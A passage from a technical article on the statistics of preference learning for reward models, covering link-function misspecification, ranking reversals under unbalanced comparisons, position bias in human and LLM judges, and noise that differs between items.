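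The cap applies when a pair is fitted alone, but the score difference between two items can exceed it when other items lie between them. If three answers have utilities 0, 3 and 6 and judges compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores differ by 1.95 between neighboring answers and by 3.89 between the best and worst. The fitted model then predicts that the best answer beats the worst 98.0% of the time, but the true rate is 94.8%.

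In an early RLHF paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They modeled these choices with a 10% chance that a person responds at random, reasoning that human error does not fall to zero as the difference in reward becomes extreme.

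Assuming that 10% of answers are random limits the influence of any single choice. If the chosen clip's score is 10 below the rejected one's, the ordinary logistic loss is about 10, and lowering the chosen clip's score by one more unit adds almost 1. With the 10% assumption, the loss levels off at −log 0.05, or about 3.0. Training then hardly adjusts the scores, because under this assumption the choice was probably a slip. However, the log-likelihood is no longer concave in the scores. The standard reward-model loss makes no allowance for random answers.

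A single careless error can distort a fitted curve that must rise to 100%. Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, give an example from research on perception, in which an observer tries to detect a visual stimulus at six strengths, with 50 trials at each. At the greatest strength, the observer answers the first 49 trials correctly, then blinks on the last and guesses wrong. If the curve must rise to 100%, this error cuts its fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560. If the curve may level off slightly lower, the slope is 1.062. The example uses a Weibull curve instead of a logistic one and places the error at an unusually high stimulus strength. Wichmann and Hill's simulations showed that the size of the bias depends heavily on where the trials lie, much as a reward model's scores depend on which pairs the judges see.

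It is uncertain how often people choose at random between chatbot answers. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the same coin-flip model for careless annotators and cite reports of preference noise above 20% in many datasets. If 20% of choices were coin flips, the cap would be 2.20. But noise can also include honest disagreement, as they stress, because annotators may legitimately prefer different answers.

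Some researchers instead model the errors as reversals. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), each annotator reports the opposite of a logistic choice with a fixed probability. A 5% reversal rate gives the same link as 10% random answers, because half of the random answers match the choice the annotator would otherwise have made.

A developer can try to estimate the reversal rate together with the rewards. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) does this, and notes that the data identify the rate only if it is restricted to be below one half. Without that restriction, flipping the sign of every reward and changing the rate from 5% to 95% would leave all the choice probabilities unchanged. The paper measures the rate on comparisons that the reward model has not trained on, because estimates from the training data are too low, presumably because a flexible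 model can fit some of the reversed labels as if they were real preferences.

### Inferring one preference from two near-certain ones

The problem with skipping the B–C comparison is an example of a more general one. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) analyzes how much a model's prediction for one pair changes when the probabilities for two other pairs change slightly, for any smooth, symmetric link that rises from 0 to 1. If judges have compared both i and j with k, the link determines P_ij, the predicted probability that i beats j, from the probabilities for those two pairs.

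The sensitivity of P_ij to P_ik is the slope of G at the reward difference between i and j, divided by its slope at the reward difference between i and k. Every such link flattens as the choice probability approaches 0 or 1, so the denominator approaches zero as i's advantage over k grows. If j stays close to i, the numerator remains large, so the sensitivity has no upper limit.

In the paper's example, the data show i beating k 99% of the time and k beating j 2% of the time. Two Bradley–Terry models both learn 2% for the second probability, but one learns 99.99% for the first and the other learns 98.01%. The first model then gives i a 99.5% chance of beating j, and the second gives it about 50%. (The paper reports 96% for the first model, but its formula gives 99.5%.) A difference of about two percentage points on a pair in the data thus leads to a difference of almost 50 points on a pair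 outside it.

A wrong link makes this worse. Suppose i beats k 99.9% of the time and j beats k 98% of the time. The implied chance that i beats j is 85% under a probit link, 95% under a logistic link and 99.9% under a Cauchy link. Even exact values for the first two probabilities don't determine the third unless the link is known. This matters for developers who compare every new answer with the same weak baseline, because the answers they most want to rank may all beat it nearly every time.

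The region of extreme sensitivity is small. Under Xu and Kankanhalli's formula for the Bradley–Terry model, if P_ik and P_kj were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the sensitivity would exceed 2 in 7.4% of cases and 10 in 0.3%. Real datasets could have more or fewer such cases, depending on how lopsided their pairs are.

Xu and Kankanhalli also tested a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on made-up preferences between dogs, cats and birds. They trained it with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model directly on the choices without a separate reward model. One animal beat a second in 99% of the training examples that compared them, the second beat the third in a share that they varied from 0 to 1, and no example compared the first with the third. The trained model's preferences swung from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data. But some of the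 large swings occurred outside the region where the theory predicts high sensitivity, and they tentatively attribute this to the model's existing biases and difficulties in training. The experiment shows that preferences can shift abruptly, but it is weaker evidence that their formula explains why.

They see a trade-off between representing strong preferences faithfully and making predictions robust. Penalising extreme confidence is one way to favour robustness. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a loss term that restrains the growth of score differences as preference probabilities approach 1, and proves that the best fit then has finite confidence. Such a penalty could offset some of the stretching that a probit link causes, but if the judges' link is heavy-tailed, the penalty would further compress large differences that the logistic fit has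 already made too small.

Kallus cites Xu and Kankanhalli among work on the consequences of wrong preference models, but tries to learn the best policy without assuming a particular link function.

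## When the order of the items survives, and when it reverses

In the three-answer examples so far, the wrong link changed the gaps between scores but never their order. With balanced comparisons, the order stays correct for any number of items and any ordinary link. But if judges compare some pairs more often than others, a better item can get a lower score than a worse one, even with unlimited data.

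### Why balanced comparisons preserve the order

With unlimited data, the fitted Bradley–Terry scores rank the items in order of utility if all choices follow the same link G, judges compare every pair equally often, and each item has its own free score. G can have any shape as long as it is symmetric and strictly increasing. The choice probabilities must also lie strictly between 0 and 1, so that finite scores exist.

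The proof has two steps. The first shows that items with more wins get higher scores. With balanced comparisons, the weights w_ij are all equal and cancel out of the score equation, leaving

Σ_{j≠i} σ(r_i − r_j) = W_i, where W_i = Σ_{j≠i} P_ij.

W_i is the number of wins item i can expect if it meets each of the others once. The left side is awkward to compare across items, because each item's sum leaves out a different term. To get around this, imagine that every item also meets itself and wins half the time. That adds σ(0) = 1/2 to the left side and 1/2 to the right:

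f(r_i) = W_i + 1/2, where f(x) = Σ_j σ(x − r_j).

The sum now runs over all items, so f is the same function for each. Since f increases with x, an item with more total wins must have a higher score.

The second step shows that better items win more. Suppose item a has a higher utility than item b. Against any third item c, a wins with probability G(u_a − u_c), which is greater than b's probability, G(u_b − u_c), because G is increasing. When a and b meet, a wins more than half the time. So a has more total wins than b, and therefore a higher score.

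Together, these steps give f(r_i) = g(u_i), where g(x) = Σ_j G(x − u_j). Each score is an increasing function of the item's utility, but the function's shape depends on the link and on the utilities of all the items. The scores can therefore rank the items correctly even when the gaps between scores don't match the gaps between utilities.

### What the proof needs from the link

The second step uses only the fact that a better item is at least as likely as a worse one to beat any given opponent, a property called strong stochastic transitivity. Every common link implies this property, but some choice patterns have it without following any strictly increasing link. In one simulation by Tang and colleagues, the better player wins 60% of the time, however far apart the two players are. The better player still has more total wins, so a balanced fit would rank everyone correctly.

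*Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points out that ranking items by their average wins gives the true order under any model with strong stochastic transitivity. A developer who has balanced data and needs only a ranking could therefore count wins instead of fitting a reward model.

Chess organisations score players with Elo ratings, which change after every game. With unlimited games and suitably small adjustments, these ratings settle on the scores of a logistic fit. Tang and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that these limiting scores rank players by average win rate if all pairs of players are equally likely to meet.

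The formal theorem relaxes the balance assumption slightly by letting some players play more often than others, as long as this doesn't affect whom they meet. More precisely, the probability that i plays j must be a product q_i q_j. The weights q_j then appear on both sides of the score equation, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

This version is useful for reward models. If a developer draws two answers to a prompt independently from the same language model, the chance of a particular pair is proportional to the product of the two answers' probabilities. Common answers then appear in more comparisons than rare ones, but the limiting order is still correct. The condition fails when strong items tend to meet strong opponents. Tang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.37 between opponents' ratings in Chatbot Arena.

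*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the same first step for RLHF and connects it to voting. In a Borda count election, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below it. An answer's average chance of winning is a rescaled version of this total, so a balanced logistic fit ranks answers by Borda count.

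Their proof also covers fits with a penalty on large scores, which developers can use to keep the scores finite. A penalty proportional to the sum of squared scores adds a multiple of x to f(x). The function still increases, so the order doesn't change. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a version of the theorem without the penalty.

### Four items in the wrong order

Suppose that items A, K, L and J have utilities 0, 3, 1.4 and −0.2, and that judges follow the probit link G(t) = Φ(t). They compare only A with K, K with L, and L with J. These comparisons form no loop, so the log-odds curve h directly gives the fitted score difference for each compared pair.

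K is 3 units better than A, and h(3) = 6.61, so the fit places K 6.61 above A. K is also 1.6 units better than L, which is 1.6 units better than J. Since h(1.6) = 2.85, the fit places K 5.70 above J. A therefore scores 0.91 below J, although it is really 0.2 units better. The scores imply a 29% chance that judges would choose A over J, but the true chance is 58%.

The table sets J to zero and compares this fit with one in which judges compare all six pairs equally often.

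| Item | True utility | Score from the three-pair chain | Score from all six pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 3.2 | 5.70 | 5.79 |
| L | 1.6 | 2.85 | 2.84 |
| A | 0.2 | −0.91 | 0.33 |
| J | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two fits nearly agree about K and L, but they disagree about which of A and J is better.

The order reverses because a probit link stretches one long step more than two short ones. The fitted score changes by 2.20 points per unit of utility over the step between A and K, but by only 1.78 over each of the steps between K and J. J is slightly further from K in utility, but the extra stretching puts A further from K in score.

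The fit can reverse A and J even when the true difference between them is not small. If J had a utility of −0.6 and L were halfway between J and K, the fit would still put J just ahead of A, even though judges comparing the two directly would prefer A 73% of the time.

Heavy tails cause the opposite error. If A stays at 0 and K at 3, but L moves to 1.6 and J to 0.2, then J is better than A. Under the previous section's Cauchy link, the long step from A to K has a score difference of h(3) = 2.17, and the two short steps, from J to L and from L to K, have h(1.4) = 1.40 each. The fit therefore places K 2.80 above J but only 2.17 above A, which puts A 0.63 ahead of J. The fit compresses the long step more than the short ones, so A appears closer to K than it is.

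If the judges' link were logistic, neither reversal could occur. The log-odds curve would be a straight line, so every route between two items would give the same total difference. Unbalanced comparisons would affect only how much data the fit needs. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) reviews such results for large numbers of items. When the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the fit can recover all the utilities even if judges compare only a small random fraction of pairs, roughly down to the point where the comparisons stop connecting all the items.

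### How easily direct comparisons fix the order

The probit reversal can disappear if judges also compare A with J occasionally. About one such comparison for every 45 of each of the other pairs makes the two scores equal, and any more puts A ahead.

So few are enough because K beats A 99.87% of the time. As the earlier probit example showed, errors in the log-odds of a nearly certain pair add little to the loss, so once there is a closed loop, the fit can substantially shrink the gap between A and K. When A and J are level, the fit's prediction for A against K is off by less than 0.2 percentage points.

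The Cauchy reversal is much harder to fix. Judges would need to compare A with J about 41 times for every 100 comparisons of each of the other pairs. Under this link, K beats A only 90% of the time, so changing the long step worsens the fit much more. A few direct comparisons are therefore less effective at preserving the order if judges make mistakes even on easy pairs.

Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) prove in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* that an item's score goes up if its results improve and all other results stay the same. The theorem holds for any set of compared pairs. It assumes a penalty on squared scores, but they note that it extends to fits without the penalty if scores may be infinite.

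This property is useful, but it concerns one item's score under two sets of results, so it doesn't guarantee that the better of two items scores higher. In the probit chain, A's score would rise if A beat K more often, but it would stay below J's until A's win rate against K rose from 0.13% to about 0.34%. The order of A and J, which are fairly similar, thus depends on a difference of about 0.2 percentage points in how often the much better K loses to A.

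### Why the smallest reversal needs four items

With three items, a chain always gives the right order. Suppose that judges compare A with B and C with B, but never A with C. A symmetric link has h(−t) = −h(t), so the fitted difference between A and C is

r_A − r_C = h(u_A − u_B) − h(u_C − u_B).

Since h is increasing, this is positive exactly when A is better than C. The same argument works for any number of items that judges compare only with one common opponent. A developer who tests every new answer only against a fixed baseline will therefore get the right order in the limit, although small errors in near-certain probabilities can have large effects, as the previous section showed.

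Adding comparisons between A and C, in any proportion, cannot cause a reversal either. Let A, B and C now run from best to worst. With three items, the score equations require

w_AB(P_AB − Q_AB) = w_BC(P_BC − Q_BC) = −w_AC(P_AC − Q_AC),

where Q is the fitted probability. If the fit understates A's chance against B, it must also understate B's chance against C and overstate A's chance against C.

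Suppose the fit put A below B. It would then understate A's chance against B, so it would have to overstate A's chance against C. But A's lower score would also make Q_AC less than Q_BC. Q_BC would be less than the true P_BC, which is no greater than P_AC, so the fit would understate A's chance against C, which is a contradiction. Similar arguments rule out the other two possible reversals. So with strong stochastic transitivity, four is the smallest number of items that a logistic fit can put in the wrong order with unlimited data.

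### A five-player example

Tang and colleagues give a more extreme reversal, with five players numbered from best to worst. Only four pairs play each other, all equally often: 1 and 2, 2 and 4, 4 and 5, and 5 and 3. Player 2 beats player 4 in 70% of their games, player 4 beats player 5 in 51%, and player 3 beats player 5 in 99%.

With player 5's score fixed at zero, the limiting scores are 5.48, 0.89, 4.60, 0.04 and 0 for players 1 to 5. Player 2 would win 60% of games against player 3, but player 3's score is 3.71 points higher, which implies that player 3 would win 98% of them.

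As in the probit chain, one long step outweighs two short ones. The single step from player 5 up to player 3 adds 4.60 points, while the two steps from player 5 up to player 2 add only 0.89 in total. Player 2 would also beat player 5 in 99% of games, but they never meet. The fit links them only through player 4, which gives player 2 a much smaller advantage than a direct comparison would.

Tang and colleagues also simulated 10,000 games and repeatedly resampled them to get intervals for the scores. The interval ran from 0.72 to 1.17 for player 2 and from 4.18 to 4.68 for player 3. An analyst who saw these intervals could easily conclude that player 3 was stronger.

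The example has strong stochastic transitivity, but no single link could produce its probabilities. Player 1 beats each of the other four in exactly 99% of games, while a strictly increasing link would give player 1 a higher chance against weaker opponents. Reversals can also occur under an ordinary probit link, as in the four-item chain.

### The right order can still take a lot of data

Even balanced comparisons guarantee the order only as the number of comparisons grows without bound. In a finite balanced dataset, the fit ranks items by their observed wins, which vary by chance. In the four-item probit example, with ten comparisons of each of the six pairs, J would get more wins than A in about 24% of datasets and tie with A in about 11%.

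*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies how such errors depend on the gaps between scores. Two items stay in the correct order whenever the error in their fitted difference is smaller than the difference itself. In a simulation with 16 items and scarce data, learning evenly spaced scores led to substantially more correct orderings than learning the original scores, which ranked the items in the same order. The advantage shrank as the amount of data grew.

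They also tested a case where no Bradley–Terry scores fit the choices. They altered the probabilities from a Bradley–Terry model without changing its limiting scores, then trained reward models on samples from both versions. With 131,072 comparisons, both sets of rewards were close to the limiting scores, with typical errors of 0.10 for the original and 0.07 for the altered version. But the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points for the altered version and 2.8 for the original. More data can therefore recover the order of the limiting scores even when the predicted probabilities remain wrong.

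### When only the majority preference holds

A weaker assumption, weak stochastic transitivity, is that the items have an order in which people prefer the higher-ranked item of any pair at least half the time. This determines the favourite in every pair but does not limit how the sizes of the advantages compare across pairs. Strong stochastic transitivity implies weak stochastic transitivity, but not the reverse.

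Under the weaker assumption, a logistic fit can get the order wrong even with balanced comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three items:

| Pair | True chance for the first item | Fitted chance |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 60% | 46% |
| a against c | 60% | 74% |
| b against c | 90% | 76% |

A majority prefers a to both b and c, and b to c. But a has 1.2 expected wins and b has 1.3, so the Bradley–Terry fit ranks b first. With c's score set to zero, b's score is about 1.17 and a's is about 1.03.

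In one example, answer a has a utility of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. Answer b has a utility of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the others, and answer c has a utility of 2 for everyone. Answer a has the highest average utility, and a majority prefers it to either alternative, but b wins more comparisons overall because nearly everyone prefers it to c.

The order of a and b also depends on how often c appears. If judges compared only a and b, the fit would put a ahead by 0.41. Suppose instead that a language model produces the three answers at different rates and the developer draws each pair independently. Then, by the product version of the theorem, b ranks above a exactly when c makes up more than a quarter of the answers. A developer could therefore change which answer ranks first by generating more or fewer copies of c, the worst answer. This could not happen under strong stochastic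 transitivity, because a better item would do at least as well as a worse one against any mix of opponents.

Fitting a different choice model does not necessarily help. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) shows that fits of random utility models, which include Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's model, do not always agree with the majority opinion. In the example above, a probit fit would also put b ahead of a.

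A developer who wants to follow majorities would regard b's victory as an error. One who wants an answer that does well against the average alternative would not, although that answer could change with the set of alternatives. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head vote. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda count can fail to select the Condorcet winner, and that reward models inherit this failure.

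### When there is no true order

Majority preferences can also form a cycle, and then no ranking agrees with all of them. Suppose people prefer a to b 60% of the time, b to c 90% of the time, and c to a 60% of the time. The expected wins are 1.0 for a, 1.3 for b and 0.7 for c, so a balanced fit returns the order b, a, c, even though most people prefer a to b and c to a. The scores alone don't reveal the cycle. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) describes such estimates as being pulled towards the best transitive approximation, and warns that this distorts the ranking.

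Some models drop the assumption of a common order. Lee and Chen (2026), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, give each pair its own log-odds m_ij, with m_ji = −m_ij. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case m_ij = u_i − u_j. To avoid overfitting, Lee and Chen limit how complex the table of log-odds can be, which lets the model estimate the odds for pairs that have never been compared.

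They tested this on professional StarCraft II matches. In this strategy game, players choose between many types of combat units, and a choice that works well against one opponent may do badly against another. Their model predicted the winner of 76.6% of the matches set aside for testing, compared with 71.3% for Bradley–Terry. In men's professional tennis, Bradley–Terry did slightly better, with 65.8% against 65.2%.

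Lee and Chen also estimate that 70% of all groups of three StarCraft players violate strong stochastic transitivity, but noisy estimates could produce many violations by themselves. If the three win probabilities in each group were independent random draws from one distribution centred on 50%, a quarter of the groups would form cycles. In two thirds of the rest, the most lopsided pairing would not be between the best and worst players. In total, 75% of the groups would violate strong transitivity. Noise is a real concern because only 1.9% of the pairs in the training data had ever met. The better predictions on new matches are stronger evidence that the game departs from a common order.

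Lee and Chen point out that without stochastic transitivity, the true probabilities do not define an overall ranking. They instead score each player by average strength within a chosen group. When the group is the full set of players, this is the same average-wins score that determines the order in a balanced logistic fit. The fit's ranking therefore still has a meaning without transitivity, but only relative to the group of opponents.

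A more flexible model also needs more data. Tang and colleagues simulated games with strong and weak stochastic transitivity and counted how many pairs each rating method put in the wrong order. When each player had played few games, Elo ratings usually did well, even though the Bradley–Terry model was wrong. Methods that allow cycles could do better only when the data were dense. So a developer who has only a few comparisons per answer and switches to such a method to avoid reversals could get more of them.

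## Asymmetric links and noise that differs between items

The order-recovery theorem in the previous section assumes that one symmetric link applies to every pair. Judges who favour whichever answer they read first break the symmetry, but showing the answers in random order largely solves this problem. If some answers are harder to judge than others, no single link describes all the pairs, and the fitted model can rank the wrong answer highest even with balanced comparisons and unlimited data.

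### Why skewed noise is not enough

Skewed noise, such as Gumbel noise, still gives a symmetric link if the two answers' noise terms are independent draws from the same distribution. Exponential noise is even more skewed, since it is never negative and has a long right tail. But if the two answers have independent exponential noise with mean 1, an answer that is better by t wins with probability 1 − e^(−t)/2, whether it comes first or second.

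An asymmetric link therefore means that position matters. Suppose that a judge reads two answers in turn and, when choosing, remembers the first only roughly. Give the first answer Gumbel noise and the second none. If t is the first answer's utility minus the second's, the first wins whenever its noise exceeds −t, which has probability

G(t) = 1 − exp(−exp(t)).

Statisticians call this the complementary log-log curve. At t = 0 it equals 1 − 1/e, so the first of two equally good answers wins 63% of the time.

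A link can be asymmetric even if judges choose each of two equally good answers half the time. Subtracting the median, 0.37, from Gumbel noise makes G(0) one half, but an answer that is better by 1 then wins 85% of the time when it comes first and 77% when it comes second. A developer who tested judges only on equally good answers would miss this asymmetry.

### What random order does

Suppose that a coin flip decides which answer comes first, and that answer i is better than answer j by t. If i comes first, it wins with probability G(t). If j comes first, the judge picks j with probability G(−t), so i wins with probability 1 − G(−t). A fit that ignores position sees the average of the two:

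Ḡ(t) = ½[G(t) + 1 − G(−t)].

The averaged link is symmetric because Ḡ(−t) = 1 − Ḡ(t). It also increases with t, because both G(t) and 1 − G(−t) do. The order-recovery theorem therefore applies to Ḡ if its other conditions hold, such as balanced comparisons. Showing every pair in both orders has the same effect.

The shape error remains. The table shows what happens under the complementary log-log link.

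| Utility difference | Better answer first | Better answer second | Average | Log-odds of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80.8% | 54.5% | 67.6% | 0.74 |
| 1 | 93.4% | 69.2% | 81.3% | 1.47 |
| 2 | 99.9% | 87.3% | 93.6% | 2.69 |
| 3 | 100.0% | 95.1% | 97.6% | 3.69 |

The log-odds per unit of utility fall from 1.48 at a difference of 0.5 to 1.23 at a difference of 3, so the fit compresses large differences relative to small ones. In the earlier example, three answers have utilities 0, 0.5 and 3, so the upper gap is five times the lower one. With balanced comparisons in random order, the fitted upper gap is 4.3 times the lower one.

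Other position effects distort the ratio in the opposite direction. In 1977 Davidson and Beaver proposed a Bradley–Terry model that adds a constant b to the log-odds of the first item, which gives the link σ(t + b). A negative b favours the second item. With b = 2, the same three answers in random order get a fitted ratio of 5.8. Position then determines many of the choices between close answers, and averaging over the two orders pulls those probabilities towards one half but affects lopsided pairs less.

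In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove that if b is not zero and the comparisons include a triangle, no Bradley–Terry scores reproduce the averaged probabilities exactly, except for special combinations of utilities. They add that the error can be small. With b = 0.5, the averaged log-odds are 0.94 times the utility difference for very close pairs and 0.96 times the difference when it is 3, so the error is almost purely one of scale.

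### When the order is not random

Suppose a developer compares two models and always shows the new model's answer first. Under the complementary log-log link, the new model would score 0.54 higher even if the two were equally good. It would still score higher if it were worse by up to 0.37, and collecting more comparisons in the same order would not correct this.

Davidson and Beaver's constant, known as a position term, can remove such a bias if the data include the right comparisons. Their model sets the log-odds of choosing i over j to r_i − r_j + b when i comes first and to r_i − r_j − b when it comes second. If judges see a pair in both orders, half the sum of the two log-odds gives the score difference, and half their difference gives b. If the new model always comes first, no amount of such data can separate its true advantage from the position effect, because only their sum can be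 estimated.

Cai and colleagues show that position effects can be separated from item scores exactly when the comparisons connect all the items and include a loop around which the position effects do not cancel. The simplest such loop is one pair shown in both orders. Three answers each compared with the other two also form such a loop, even if each pair appears in only one order.

But the triangle is less reliable because it depends on the logistic link. Suppose the earlier probit judges compare answers A, B and C, with utilities 2, 1 and 0. They have no position bias but always see the better answer first. The fit estimates b by adding the log-odds for A over B and B over C and subtracting those for A over C. This gives 1.67 + 1.67 − 3.76 = −0.42, a spurious preference for the second answer. The error also inflates each of the three score differences by 0.42. If the judges saw every pair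 in both orders, the estimate of b would correctly be zero.

Even with data from both orders, a constant b absorbs the whole position effect only if the judges' link is σ(t + b), up to a change of unit. No single b works under the complementary log-log link, because half the difference between an answer's log-odds of being chosen in the two orders varies with the utility difference. It is 0.54 for equal answers, 0.92 at a utility difference of 1 and 2.73 at a difference of 2.

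Adding a position term can make the shape error worse. When fitted to one pair at a time, the model with a position term turns utility differences of 1 and 2 into score differences of 1.73 and 4.66, a ratio of 2.7. A model that ignores order, fitted to the same choices, gives 1.47 and 2.69, a ratio of 1.8, which is closer to the true ratio of 2. So a position term doesn't necessarily help a developer who already randomises the order.

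Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, doubts that White's advantage from moving first in chess is constant. Stronger players may exploit it better, so the paper's model lets it vary with the two players' average strength. The direct evidence is weak. In 11,802 decisive games between similarly rated players, White's advantage seemed to rise slightly among the strongest players, but Glickman calls the result inconclusive.

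The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position affects language-model judges most when two answers are close in quality. This is consistent with a constant b. With b = 0.5, swapping the order changes the choice probability by 24 percentage points when the answers are equal but by only 5 points when their scores differ by 3.

### Measured position effects

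Developers often use language models as cheaper substitutes for human judges, and most recent measurements concern these models. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, had three models choose between the answers in 27,734 randomly ordered pairs. Gemini 3 Flash chose the second answer 52.1% of the time, GPT-5.1 53.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 61.2%. A constant position term for Sonnet would have to be at least 0.46 in size, because differences in quality between the answers reduce its effect on the overall percentage.

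The paper also reports a rate of almost exactly 50% for people, but Wedgwood and colleagues shuffled the order of human choices from existing datasets, so this figure would be close to 50% whatever bias the people had.

Other tests also find that the bias varies greatly between judges and more often favours the second option:

- In *PerSo* (2026), a test of social intelligence in persuasion, 12 of 15 models chose the first option between 45% and 58% of the time. The other three chose the second 60% to 65.5% of the time.
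- *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns advertising in chatbot answers, fitted an order term for eight model judges. Only GPT-5.4 had confidence intervals that included zero in both test conditions. Most of the others favoured the second version.
- *BayesJudge* (2026) estimated position coefficients of −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5 when they compared summaries. Among 908 pairs on which order affected Haiku's verdict, it chose whichever summary came second in 794 and whichever came first in one.

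To test the effect of unbalanced order, Cai and colleagues took the five most order-sensitive of 21 model judges, kept all their choices in one order and discarded 95% of those in the other. A fit that pooled the judges and ignored order then became markedly worse at predicting human choices, while fits with a position term for each judge remained stable. This imbalance can occur in practice, since the pairs in PandaLM, one of their three datasets, originally appeared in only one order.

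When the order of the two answers is random, a choice that depends only on position becomes a coin flip. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which language models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. Position decided between 8% and 84% of the items in a run, with a median of 40%. If position decided 40% of the choices for every pair, however lopsided, the better answer could never win more than 80% of the time. The log-odds could then not exceed 1.39, as with the random answers discussed earlier. The log-odds would be less compressed if position mainly decided the close pairs.

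One of these results also shows how random order can fail. When Llama 3.1 70B judged product descriptions, position decided 72% of the items with its own descriptions but 26% of those with other models' descriptions. On items where it made the same choice in both orders, its own descriptions did about as well against the human ones as the other models' did. Over all its choices, its own descriptions had a win rate about 20 percentage points lower than the other models'. Mixtral 8x22B showed the opposite pattern, so this was not a general bias against a model's own writing. Averaging over the two orders makes each pair's probabilities symmetric but does not give all pairs the same link.

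### Noise that belongs to the item

Thurstone's general law already allowed noise to differ between items. He called the standard deviation of an item's noise its "discriminal dispersion" and expected it to be large for ambiguous items. The probit link assumes equal dispersions, an assumption he considered suitable only for rather coarse scaling.

If the noise terms are independent and normal with standard deviations s_i and s_j, the probability of choosing i over j is

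P_ij = Φ((u_i − u_j)/√(s_i² + s_j²)),

a formula that *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) gives for Thurstone's model. The probability now depends on the two spreads as well as the utility difference, so no single link fits all the pairs. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three specimens, in which B's spread is one and a half times A's, and C's is one and a half times B's. People prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time, but the second gap is 50% larger than the first.

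Unequal noise spreads can also reverse the order. Suppose answers A, B and C have utilities 1, 0.8 and 0 and noise spreads 5, 0.1 and 0.1, and judges compare every pair equally often.

| Pair | True chance for the first answer | Fitted chance |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 51.6% | 35.5% |
| A against C | 57.9% | 74.1% |
| B against C | almost 100% | 83.9% |

A has the highest utility and beats each of the others more than half the time. But its expected wins are 0.516 + 0.579 = 1.10, while B's are 0.484 + 1.00 = 1.48. A balanced logistic fit ranks items by their total wins, so it puts B first. With C's score fixed at zero, the limiting scores are 1.65 for B and 1.05 for A. A probit fit that assumed equal spreads would also put B first.

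The reversal occurs because A's noise makes all its comparisons nearly even. A loses to C 42% of the time, while B almost never does, which violates strong stochastic transitivity. Judges would have to compare A with B about 13 times as often as each of the other pairs for the fit to rank A above B.

When two answers are close in utility, even a modest difference in spread can decide which ranks higher. In the example above, B overtakes A once A's spread exceeds about 1. With spreads of 2, 1 and 1 and utilities of 2.2, 2 and 0, A has 1.37 expected wins and B has 1.39.

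Noise can also help an item. If all three utilities in the original example change sign, A becomes the worst answer but has more expected wins than B (0.90 versus 0.52). An answer that people judge inconsistently wins less often than it should against weaker answers and more often than it should against stronger ones, so its rank depends on which answers it is compared with.

### Evidence for unequal spreads

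Thurstone measured such differences in *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*. He asked 250 pupils at a Chicago high school which of two nationalities or races they would rather associate with, for all 78 pairs of 13 groups. With equal spreads, the fitted proportions differed from the actual ones by 3.6 percentage points on average. Giving each group its own spread reduced the average error to 2.5 points, but this added 12 free parameters, so some improvement was inevitable. The scale values generally changed most for the groups with the largest spreads.

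His method assumed that the spreads were not too far apart. *A Solution for Case III of the Law of Comparative Judgment* (Burros and Gibson, 1954) later removed this restriction. By Thurstone's count, estimating the spreads also requires at least four items. If the noise terms are independent, n items have 2n − 2 unknown utilities and spreads, and four is the smallest number of items that gives as many pairs as unknowns, with six of each. A prompt with only two answers is therefore not enough to estimate their separate spreads.

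Unequal noise variances distort the fit only if they make the noise larger in some comparisons than in others, and that depends partly on how the items' noise terms are correlated. Cattelan gives an example with three items whose noise variances are 0.75, 1.5 and 1.25. With the right correlations, the noise difference has a variance of 2 for every pair, so the choices look exactly as they would if the noise were independent with a variance of 1 for every item.

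### Whether the higher mean is the right target

A chatbot answer could have a large spread because it is hard to judge. Someone without the relevant training might take a correct but technical explanation for either an expert's answer or confident nonsense. If A is such an answer, its utility is 1 for everyone and the noise is only error in judging it. Choosing B is then a mistake, and a developer who rewards B's style over A's trains the language model to favour answers that are easy to recognise as decent.

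A large spread could also reflect real disagreement, as with a joke that some people love and others find offensive. Thurstone interpreted the spreads in his school data as variation in attitudes. In that case, A is worth 1 on average but less than C to about 42% of people, while B is worth close to 0.8 to everyone. A has the higher mean only because the people who like it gain so much. Preferring A for its higher mean assumes that one person's gain can make up for another's loss, and that a unit of utility counts equally for everyone. A developer who wants to avoid answers that many users dislike could reasonably choose B.

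A would narrowly win a majority vote, so majority rule does not explain why the fit ranks B above A either. As in a Borda count, B's score rises because B beats C almost every time, and how strongly A's admirers prefer A has no effect.

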